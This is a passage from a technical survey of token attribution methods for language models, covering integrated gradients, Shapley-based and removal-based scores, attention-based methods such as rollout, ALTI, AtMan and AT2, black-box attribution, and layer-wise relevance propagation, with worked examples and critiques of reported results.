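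Completeness fixes the total but not how a method divides it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value at every point on the line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be switched on, give each input half. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one to the other "somewhat subjective".

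A complete set of scores also does not predict the effect of removing a token. In the example with two redundant inputs, each has an IG score of 0.5, but removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1. The scores correctly add up to the change in output between the baseline and the full input, but deleting one token is a different experiment.

### The baseline

IG scores divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. In the saturation example, if the baseline is 1.5 instead of 0, the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the IG score is 0.

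For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance, even though it isn't a valid text input. They also advise choosing a baseline where the target score is close to zero, so that the attributions can be interpreted as dividing up the output itself. An autoregressive model's logit need not be near zero with all-zero embeddings, so anyone reporting IG scores for a logit should also report its value at the baseline.

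Bastings and Filippova mention a baseline that repeats a mask token, for models that have one. When a baseline is made of real tokens, any input token that matches the baseline at its position gets a score of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it, because $\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}'_i$ is zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other baselines, including the average input, random samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices and that papers should report them.

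Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, present a case in which they say IG fails. Their function is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with an input of (0, 0) and a baseline of (−1, −1). IG gives both $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of zero, although raising $x_1$ above 2 would change the output. But IG divides the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and here the output is zero at both, so the zero scores are correct. Measuring the effect of a larger input requires a different baseline or a different method.

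### The steps and the path

Software approximates the average using gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points. With a zero baseline and a single step at the real input, IG equals gradient × input. In the saturation example, one step gives a score of 0, three steps give 0.67, five give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the scores within 5% of its correct value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the measured difference and using more steps if they don't. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can miss errors on individual tokens that cancel in the sum.

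Adding more steps to IG can't fix a path that passes through unsuitable inputs. The vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "Oslo" normally matches no token, and on the straight-line path every position holds such a vector at once. *Jacobian Scopes* examined this problem in a Llama 3.2 model predicting "liberal". The plain gradient norm highlighted "Columbia" in the prompt, whereas IG gave disproportionately high scores to the earliest tokens. When the embeddings were scaled to about 1% of their full size, the gradients were large and concentrated at the start of the text, probably because the model tends to attend to the first positions whatever they contain. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

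This example shows how inputs unlike any real text can dominate the average. But it is only one example, and the paper reduced each IG vector to its L2 norm, so signed IG scores may not be distorted in the same way.

Researchers have responded with two methods that change the path. Discretised IG, by Sanyal and Ren, replaces the straight line with a route through points close to the embeddings of real tokens. Sequential IG moves one token at a time from the baseline to its real value and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. This keeps most of the input natural, but it requires a separate path for every token. By the same calculus that gives completeness, the signed total for each token equals the effect of replacing that token alone with the baseline. This makes the method equivalent to leave-one-out, so two redundant mentions of Oslo would again both score zero.

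### Jacobian Scopes: a different target in one pass

*Jacobian Scopes* keeps the gradient at the real input and varies what it explains. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the final vector at the last position and $W$ the matrix that turns it into logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial \mathbf{y} / \partial \mathbf{x}_t$ contains the slope of every entry of $\mathbf{y}$ with respect to every entry of token $t$'s embedding. The method chooses a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and scores each token by

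$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert \mathbf{v}^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

Backpropagating the single number $\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{y}$ gives this score for all tokens at once, so nobody has to compute the full Jacobian. There are three choices of $\mathbf{v}$:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of $W$ for a chosen token. The score is then the L2 gradient norm of that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of $\mathbf{y}$ changes the predicted distribution fastest. This is the leading eigenvector of $W^\top(\text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top)W$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of predicted probabilities.
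- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $\mathbf{y}$ itself, so it explains the length of $\mathbf{y}$. A longer vector multiplies all the logits by a larger factor, which makes the distribution sharper and the model more confident.

Temperature Scope suits numerical predictions. When a Llama model continued a chaotic series of two-digit numbers, its probabilities formed a bell shape over about 20 values. Temperature Scope attributed the model's confidence, which sets the width of the bell, to earlier stretches of the series that resembled the most recent one.

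The paper tested the scores by zeroing the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combining the falls in the correct word's log-probability into one number. It used six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories whose last word depends on distant context and one of German–English translations. Fisher Scope beat both IG and gradient × input in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and tied with IG in the other. In those 11, its lead over the better of the two was small, between 0.02 and 0.11. On the stories with the larger Llama model, for example, the combined fall was 1.17 for Fisher Scope, 1.12 for gradient × input, 0.67 for IG and 0.23 for random tokens.

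Fisher and Temperature Scope did this without information about which word was correct. The paper infers that influence on the whole distribution is a better indicator of what the model relies on than influence on one logit. On the Llama models, though, Semantic Scope was at most 0.03 behind the best of the three, so an ordinary gradient norm already provided most of the advantage over random removal.

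### HETA: adding curvature, a gate and masking

Pramanik and colleagues take the opposite approach and add more measurements. HETA scores token $i$'s contribution to a target token at position $T$ as

$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, I_i\big)$$

with both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, set to 0.5 by default.

The gate $M_T[i]$ estimates how much information flows from token $i$ to the target $T$. It follows attention weights through the layers along paths that end at $T$ and multiplies them by the size of the vectors that attention passes on. The gate values for all tokens add to one.

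The curvature term $S_i$ comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the embeddings change. For a 512-token prompt and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this matrix would have about two million rows and as many columns. HETA multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of 1s and −1s and averages the size of the results. This takes only some extra backpropagation and doesn't require building the matrix.

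The last term, $I_i$, is the KL divergence between the predicted distributions with and without token $i$ masked. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$I_i = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P_{\text{masked}}^{(i)}(v)}$$

All three parts are zero or positive, so HETA can't identify tokens that worked against the output. The gate can also override the measured effect of masking. Ignoring curvature, a token with a gate value of 0.01 and a divergence of 2 would score 0.01, while one with a gate value of 0.3 and a divergence of only 0.1 would score 0.015. (These values are invented.)

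Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term by saying that it remains informative where gradients vanish. This is true at the bottom of a smooth valley, where the slope is zero but the surface bends, but not under saturation. The second derivative is also zero at $x = 2$ in the earlier example and in the flat region of HETA's own example, so the masking term would have to detect the token's effect there. The estimator also measures only curvature within one token's embedding, so it leaves out interactions between tokens, which are part of the stated reason for using second derivatives.

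The paper reports large gains on Soft-NC, which measures how the output distribution shifts when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. With GPT-J on a dataset of long-distance word associations, HETA scored 10.3, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. Averaged over the datasets, HETA scored 9.78, compared with 4.31 without the gate and between 2.23 and 3.12 for each component alone. In another test, HETA's top five tokens after an intervention inside the model included a piece of known evidence in 86% of cases. That rate fell least without curvature, to 77%, compared with 73% without the masking term and 70% without the gate.

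These results need independent replication because some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. On HETA's own test set, the paper reports scores of up to 5.10 on a measure that cannot exceed 1 under its definition.

The reported running times raise similar doubts. The paper gives the same figure for full HETA on prompts of 512 and 1,024 tokens: 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, with GPT-J on an A100 GPU. That is under half a second per example, which seems too fast. Masking each of 512 tokens in turn requires roughly 3,000 trillion arithmetic operations per example, or about ten seconds at the GPU's peak speed. Reusing the work done on the unchanged start of each prompt would only roughly halve the computation. The relative times may be more informative. Approximating the Hessian with a simpler matrix cut the running time from 455 to 330 seconds, and replacing curvature with squared gradients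 cut it to 240.

### What gradient scores require

All these methods need access to the model's weights, as Miglani and colleagues note, but methods that only remove or replace tokens do not. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its responses therefore can't use the gradient-based methods.

With the weights available, a gradient norm or gradient × input takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many input tokens there are. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. The backward pass was shorter because the software didn't have to compute gradients for the weights. IG needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, so 100 steps take about 100 times as much computation. HETA's masking term adds a run for every token. A separate map for each token in a 500-token response needs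 500 backward passes, but a single map for the summed log-probability of the response needs one.

Memory is often the tighter limit on long contexts. Backpropagation uses intermediate results from every layer and position, so the memory needed to store them grows at least in proportion to the context length. A simple implementation of attention also stores a weight for every pair of positions, which takes memory proportional to the square of the length. Discarding some of these results and recomputing them during the backward pass saves memory but takes longer.

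Another option is to split the context into overlapping windows. Pramanik and colleagues report that 512-token windows, combined with the simpler Hessian, reduced HETA's peak memory from 53.2 to 31.7 gigabytes for batches of eight 1,024-token prompts. They acknowledge that windows can miss interactions between distant parts of a text, which are often the reason for attributing a long context.

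## Scores computed by removing tokens or reading attention

Removing tokens and rerunning the model requires no gradients, so it takes little more memory than running the model normally. But it needs repeated runs, and for leave-one-out the number of runs grows with the length of the prompt. Other methods remove tokens in groups, which accounts for how tokens act together but requires choosing which groups to try.

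### Redundant tokens

The function $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ from the discussion of IG can stand for a prompt that mentions Oslo twice when one mention would be enough. Each $x$ is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is not. The function $g = x_1 x_2$ stands for the opposite case, a prompt with two facts that the model needs together. With both tokens present, the methods give these results:

| | $f$: either token is enough | $g$: both tokens are necessary |
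|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| IG with a zero baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When there are two tokens, a token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over the two orders in which the tokens can be put back into an empty prompt. For $f$, the first token put back raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second doesn't change it, so each token averages 0.5. For $g$, the first doesn't change the output and the second raises it from 0 to 1, so each token again averages 0.5.

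Each score correctly measures the effect of its own intervention, so a disagreement between two methods isn't evidence that either has failed. The choice between them depends on what the user wants to do. A user who plans to delete a single sentence from a prompt needs the leave-one-out score, but that score would mislead a user who wants to know whether the model used a repeated fact at all. Shapley values and IG find the repeated fact, but unlike leave-one-out scores, they can't show whether two tokens duplicate each other or depend on each other.

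### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

For $n$ tokens, with $N$ as the set of all of them, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the target score when the prompt contains only the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. The values add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one, so they satisfy completeness.

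Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is $2^{1000}$ runs, or about $10^{301}$. Sampling gives an estimate by restoring the tokens one at a time in a random order and averaging each token's effect over many such orders. Each order takes about 1,000 runs, and a stable average requires many orders.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, obtains the same values from a regression. It fits a linear model that predicts the target score from which tokens are present, and weights a subset of $s$ tokens by

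$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

This weighting is greatest for subsets that keep almost all or almost none of the tokens. If the regression includes every subset and constrains the scores to add up to the total difference, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice the software samples subsets, and a regression with 1,000 unknown scores needs at least about 1,000 sampled subsets unless it makes some further assumption.

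### Fitting a linear model to random removals

LIME, an older method by Ribeiro and colleagues, also fits a linear model to random removals but doesn't estimate Shapley values. By default it uses thousands of runs, regardless of input length, according to *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

*ContextCite* reduces the number by assuming that only a few parts of a context matter for any one statement. It treats each sentence as a unit, keeps or deletes each at random with equal probability, and records the probability $p$ of the original response. It then chooses an intercept $b$ and one weight $w_i$ per sentence to minimise

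$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Big(\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $v_{ki}$ is 1 if run $k$ kept sentence $i$. The log-odds replace the probability because they have no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model. The last term, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With the penalty, 32 runs were enough to fit a weight for each sentence; without it, they would have been too few. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both had about the same effect as adding up their separate effects. In tests on summarisation and question answering, *ContextCite* with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms and average attention. The assumption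 that only a few sentences matter is less safe for a response that draws a little on every part of the context.

In the example of two redundant tokens, an unpenalised linear fit to $f$ itself over the four possible subsets gives each token a weight of 0.5, with an intercept of 0.25. It predicts 0.25 for the empty prompt, 0.75 for either token alone and 1.25 for both, whereas the real values are 0, 1 and 1. Every prediction is wrong by 0.25. An analyst can measure this kind of error on removals that the fit didn't use and find out that the tokens interact, which leave-one-out scores don't reveal.

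For a 1,000-token prompt, the methods so far need roughly these numbers of runs:

| Method | Forward passes | Units scored |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | tokens |
| Exact Shapley values | about $10^{301}$ | tokens |
| Sampled Shapley values | about 1,000 per random order | tokens |
| KernelSHAP | at least about 1,000 | tokens |
| LIME | thousands by default | tokens or words |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | sentences |

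### From sentences down to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present MExGen, which saves model runs by scoring in detail only the parts of the context that are likely to matter. It first divides the context into large units, such as sentences, and scores them. It then splits the highest-scoring units into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of large and small units. In their example, a model uses a two-sentence biography to answer where Beyoncé was born. MExGen splits the sentence that mentions Houston and leaves the one about her profession whole.

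Suppose a 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences of 25 tokens each. Scoring the sentences by leave-one-out takes 41 runs. If MExGen then splits the top three into 25 pieces each, the second round has 37 sentences and 75 pieces, which take 112 more runs. The total is 153 runs, compared with 1,001 for removing each token separately. But if two sentences both state the answer, leave-one-out scores both near zero in the first round, and MExGen may not split either of them.

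MExGen can use other scoring methods that reduce this risk. C-LIME fits a linear model with 5 to 10 runs per unit and removes only a few units at a time, so the altered prompts stay closer to the original than in *ContextCite*, which deletes about half the context in every run. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values from removals among neighbouring units only, so it can detect redundancy between adjacent sentences but not between distant ones.

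The main test removed the highest-scored units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen with C-LIME or L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP, a Shapley-based method for long texts, on seven of eight pairs of model and dataset, even though PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs. For Llama-3-8B on a question-answering dataset, the best version of MExGen scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. MExGen with plain leave-one-out scored at most 2.5 points below the better of the other two versions. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from dividing the text at sentence and phrase boundaries and refining step by step, rather than from the more elaborate scoring in C-LIME and L-SHAP.

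### Plausible replacements and bounded noise

Deleting half a context, or even one word, can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace tokens with plausible ones instead. Their method starts with random scores and repeats four steps:

1. It selects 30% of the tokens at random.
2. It replaces them with guesses from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words.
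3. It measures the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token.
4. It adds $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running scores of the replaced tokens and subtracts the same amount from the others.

If the target's probability falls by 0.6, for example, each replaced token gains about 1.39 and each of the others loses the same amount. An unimportant token also gains when it is replaced together with an important one, but this averages out over many random groups. ReAGent stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the target is still among the model's top three candidates.

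Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Their measures zero random parts of the token embeddings in proportion to the scores. When results were averaged over tasks or models, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons, though no method was best in every individual case. The prompts averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, and ReAGent still took between 108 and 364 steps on average. The amount of computation it would need for a 1,000-token prompt is unknown.

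It is less clear that the good results come from using plausible words. When Zhao and Shan used random words instead, Soft-NC scores were higher for all six models, and scores on their other measure were higher for four. But the random version also ran for thousands of steps, so it had many more chances to refine its token scores. The comparison does show that the method reaches its stopping point much sooner with plausible replacements.

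Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, leave every token in place and add random noise to its embedding. For each token, a binary search finds the largest amount of noise that doesn't change the model's top prediction. Noiser takes the smallest of these amounts, $k_{\min}$, and applies it to one token at a time:

$$s_i = p(\mathbf{x}) - p(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } \mathbf{x}_i + k_{\min}\mathbf{n})$$

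where $\mathbf{n}$ is a vector of random numbers and $p$ is the probability of the predicted token. Every token thus receives the same disturbance, and it is small enough to keep the prediction intact. With 10 search steps per token, a 1,000-token prompt needs about 11,000 runs, even before any averaging over different noise vectors.

Noiser had the highest score for all six models on all three tasks. Averaged over models, it scored 1.81 on factual completions and 5.07 on long-distance word associations, compared with 0.59 and 3.01 for the next-best method on each task. The scores are logarithms of the ratio to a random attribution. On the second task, eight of the nine competing methods have identical results for two Gemma models of different sizes, so one model's results may be a copying error.

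The test may also favor Noiser, because zeroing random parts of embeddings is closer to adding noise to them than to deleting words. Any such advantage would shrink if the test deleted words instead. An unchanged prediction also doesn't prove that the noisy input is like the training data, since an embedding with noise added generally matches no token, like the intermediate points on the path of integrated gradients.

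### Attention weights as scores

Attention weights require almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them. The simplest score for a token is the average of the attention weights on it over all heads and layers. *ContextCite* found that this average did nearly as well as its own method on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so good results on one model don't guarantee good results on another.

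An attention weight determines how much of a vector moves from one position to another, but the effect also depends on the vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 moves less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Later layers may also make little use of what arrives. The weights therefore don't show what changes the model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) cites two early studies that tested this directly. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and that they could often alter the weights without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights partly predicted the effect of zeroing them, but that gradients predicted it better.

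Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, tries to follow information through the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A^l$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection that carries each position's own vector forward, and multiplies the results:

$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5A^l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

The row of $R$ for the last position gives the scores.

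The equal split is an assumption. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the proportions in models that fill in missing words and found that attention contributed considerably less than half.

In a deep autoregressive model, rollout's multiplication of matrices across layers also shifts credit towards the start of the text, whatever the prompt contains, because the causal mask lets credit reach the first position but never leave it. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and the second position gives 60% of its attention to the first token and 40% to itself in every layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, the shares are 30% and 70%. Over two layers, the first token receives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 of the credit, and over 32 layers it receives more than 99.99%.

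### Counting the value vectors

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, correct the scores within each layer. Apart from constant terms, the output $\mathbf{y}_i$ of an attention block is a sum of vectors $T_i(\mathbf{x}_j)$, one from each position $j$. Each already includes the attention weight, the value vector, the residual connection and the normalisation that rescales the result. Their method, ALTI, gives more credit to a vector the closer it lies to the output:

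$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert \mathbf{y}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \mathbf{y}_i - T_i(\mathbf{x}_j) \rVert_1\big)$$

If the vectors (5, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 0), ALTI gives the first all the credit and the second none, because the second points away from the result. Unlike a comparison of lengths, ALTI takes direction into account, but it does not give negative scores to tokens that worked against the output.

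ALTI beat gradient methods in every tested configuration of three BERT-type models. In these models, every position can receive information from the whole text, so the results don't show how accurate ALTI is on autoregressive models. ALTI also combines layers by multiplication, as rollout does, so some drift towards the first token should remain, and it leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Neither ALTI nor rollout uses a target score, so each method's heatmap for a given position would be the same whether the analyst asked about "noir" or "blanc".

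Value zeroing tests a token's influence by setting its value vector to zero, so that attention passes on nothing from that token, and measuring how much another position's vector changes direction. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method and evaluated it on BERT-type models. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used it to measure, layer by layer, how much each word in a sentence shaped the vector of a target word. Because the method intervenes on and measures internal vectors, even a large change may have little effect on the next token.

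### Changing attention and measuring the output

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) measures how changing the attention to a token affects the model's prediction. It multiplies every attention score for that token by 0.1, in all heads and layers, before the softmax turns the scores into weights. The token's attribution is the resulting rise in the target's cross-entropy (its negative log-probability). For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", "burgers" got the highest attribution. Like leave-one-out, AtMan needs 1,001 runs for a 1,000-token prompt, but it keeps the token in the text, so later tokens keep their positions.

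But AtMan's multiplication can also increase attention to a token that was receiving little. A score of 4 becomes 0.4, which lowers the token's weight, but a score of −4 becomes −0.4, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by about 37.

Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one token often fails when the input is redundant, so they suppress all tokens with similar embeddings together. They designed this method mainly for images, where one object covers many patches, but it would also suppress two mentions of Oslo together. However, it risks treating similar tokens as duplicates. "Oslo" and "Bergen" may have similar embeddings, although a prompt can depend on the difference between them.

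Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, add a number to the attention scores instead of multiplying them. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a model three contradictory passwords and increased the attention scores of the second. Its probability rose from about 14% to 40%, and it overtook the first. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) turns this into an attribution method by searching for the biases that make a chosen output most likely. It assigns each token one bias $\alpha_i$, shared across all heads and layers, and minimises

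$$\mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}) = -\log p_{\text{bias}}(y_{\text{target}} \mid \mathbf{x}, \boldsymbol{\alpha}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards biases that raise the target's probability. The second penalises high biases through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which rises from 0 to 1. The learned biases are the attribution scores. Adding a bias avoids AtMan's problem with negative scores, because a positive bias always favours a token and a negative one always disfavours it.

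Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the objective's penalty without changing the model's attention, because softmax depends only on differences between its inputs. The objective therefore has no definite minimum, and the scores must also depend on where the optimisation starts and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues report that results vary between runs and examples, which they attribute to the irregular shape of the target's likelihood. They also note the computation required, since every prompt needs its own optimisation, with a forward and a backward pass at each step. In their tests, which hid a known decisive passage in a long text, ABO still placed more of its score on the relevant parts than the other methods did.

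ABO also measures something different from leave-one-out. It gives high scores to tokens that would make the output more likely if the model attended to them more. A token that the model overlooked could therefore score highly even though removing it would change nothing.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary attention weights but learn which heads are informative. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $s$ as

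$$w(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Here $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $l$ to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are the same for every prompt. AT2 masks random halves of the input in many training examples and fits the coefficients so that the scores predict the resulting changes in the response's probability as closely as possible.

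In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the field goals in an American football report. The head with the highest coefficient attended to words that seemed very relevant to the answer, while the head with the smallest coefficient attended to seemingly unrelated words.

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. The trained AT2 then scored a new response in less than half the time of a single forward pass. Fitting a new linear model from 32 runs for each response would use as much compute as AT2's training after about 2,000 responses. Leave-one-out on 1,000-token prompts would do so after about 64 responses, if the training prompts are of similar length.

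AT2 was about as accurate as linear models fitted separately to each response using many removals, and it beat gradient norms and average attention. It also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general dataset did about as well as those trained on the target task. Attention weights evidently contain information about what affects the output, but the analyst needs removal experiments to extract it. The resulting scores therefore depend on the choices made in those experiments, including the use of masking to remove tokens and the assumption that the effects of separate removals add together.

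### Without access to the weights

Many commercial models return only text, sometimes with log-probabilities, so users can't compute gradients, read attention or add noise to embeddings. They can still remove words from the prompt, but they pay by the token, and leave-one-out on a 1,000-token prompt sends about a million tokens to the model.

*ContextCite* and ReAGent work without the model's weights as long as the service returns the probability of a specified text. A service may list only the few most likely tokens at each step, though, and removing an important sentence can push the original words off that list. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to the logits of the whole vocabulary when they use log-probabilities.

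When the service returns only text, MExGen has the model write a new response to each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original response. In the Beyoncé example, the original is "She was born and raised in Houston", and "She was born in Houston" gets a similarity of 0.4, while "Not in the context" gets 0.01. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings from five similarity measures with those from log-probabilities and found correlations between 0.43 and 0.58 in two settings, so text-only scores are a usable but rough substitute. The rankings differ partly because a new response shows what the model would write without a sentence, while a log-probability shows how likely the original words remain.

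In a user study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 57% of participants thought a text-based measure explained the model's summary better, and 35% preferred log-probabilities. The researchers take this to mean that having access to only the model's text may sometimes involve no loss. But participants could judge only how convincing the explanations looked, so the result concerns plausibility, not faithfulness.

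Another option is to ask the model which parts of the prompt mattered. On two summarisation datasets, such self-explanations were less faithful than MExGen's scores in every comparison. The gap was small for DeepSeek-V3 on one dataset (13.5 against 14.1) and larger for the smaller Granite 3.3 model. An analyst could also compute attributions on an open model in place of the closed one. Liu and colleagues substitute smaller models to save computation, and find that the attributions match the target model's less closely as the substitute gets smaller.

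Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain a model's responses without querying the model at explanation time. They collect its responses to many prompts and train a separate network to distinguish genuine pairs of prompt and response from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. Rezaee and colleagues describe the resulting attributions as observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence could fit the response well even if the model had already learned the fact in training and would have written the same thing without that sentence. Testing for this requires removing the sentence and querying the model again.

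## Rules that pass the output score back through the network

An analyst who has the model's weights can trace an output score back through the network without rerunning the model for each token. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score, usually a logit, and divides it among the activations in the last layer that produced it. It then divides each share among the activations one layer back, and repeats this until it reaches the input embeddings. A token's attribution is the sum of the shares across its embedding. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to measure the importance of attention heads in a transformer.

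LRP's term for a share is relevance, and its central requirement is conservation. The relevances $R_i$ in every layer, from the embeddings (layer 0) to the last layer $L$, must add up to the same total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = f(\mathbf{x})$$

If the logit of "Oslo" is 14, the relevances in each layer add up to 14. This conservation resembles the completeness of IG, but LRP divides the score itself rather than its difference from a baseline value.

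Conservation fixes the total score but not each input's share. Splitting every score evenly among the inputs would also conserve the total, but it would reveal nothing about the model. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that the way a score is divided at each operation should approximate that operation's behaviour. LRP therefore has a separate rule for each type of operation.

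### The epsilon rule

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input relevance in proportion to its term in that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Suppose a layer with no bias computes $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ from the inputs 2 and 1. The two terms are 6 and −2, so $z$ is 4. If $z$ has received a relevance of 8 from the layers above, $x_1$ gets 6/4 of it, which is 12, and $x_2$ gets −2/4 of it, which is −4. The total is still 8, and the negative relevance shows that $x_2$ lowered the output. When an input feeds several outputs, its relevance is the sum of what it gets from each.

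A bias also receives a share of the relevance. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to $z$ and the bias adds 1, $z$ is 5, and a relevance of 10 divides into 12, −4 and 2. The bias's share of 2 isn't passed further back, so the token scores can add up to less than the logit even when the calculation is correct.

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the two terms were 5 and −4.99, the output would be 0.01 and the inputs would receive 500 and −499 times the incoming relevance. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would halve both multiples, but it would also absorb half of the relevance. Software normally uses a much smaller value, which would barely reduce these multiples.

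Activation functions, the non-linear functions in feed-forward blocks, each have one input and one output, so all the output's relevance passes to the input.

### What breaks in a transformer

The epsilon rule works because a linear layer's output is a sum of separate contributions. Normalisation, multiplication and softmax don't have that form, and a transformer uses all three in every layer.

A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient × input, summed over the whole vector, measures the effect of this kind of scaling, so it is nearly zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculate in *XAI for Transformers* that only about a millionth of the relevance passes through the layer if the vector's entries have a variance of 1 and the layer uses a typical stabilising constant of $10^{-6}$. To fix this,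 they treat the divisor as a fixed number, which makes the layer linear. Achtibat and colleagues adopt the same rule and derive it from an approximation around zero.

Multiplication causes the opposite problem. For a product $ab$, gradient × input gives the full value $ab$ to each factor, so the attributions add up to $2ab$. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP gives each factor half of $ab$. These halves are the Shapley values of the product with a baseline of zero, like the 0.5 and 0.5 in the earlier example of two facts that a model needs together.

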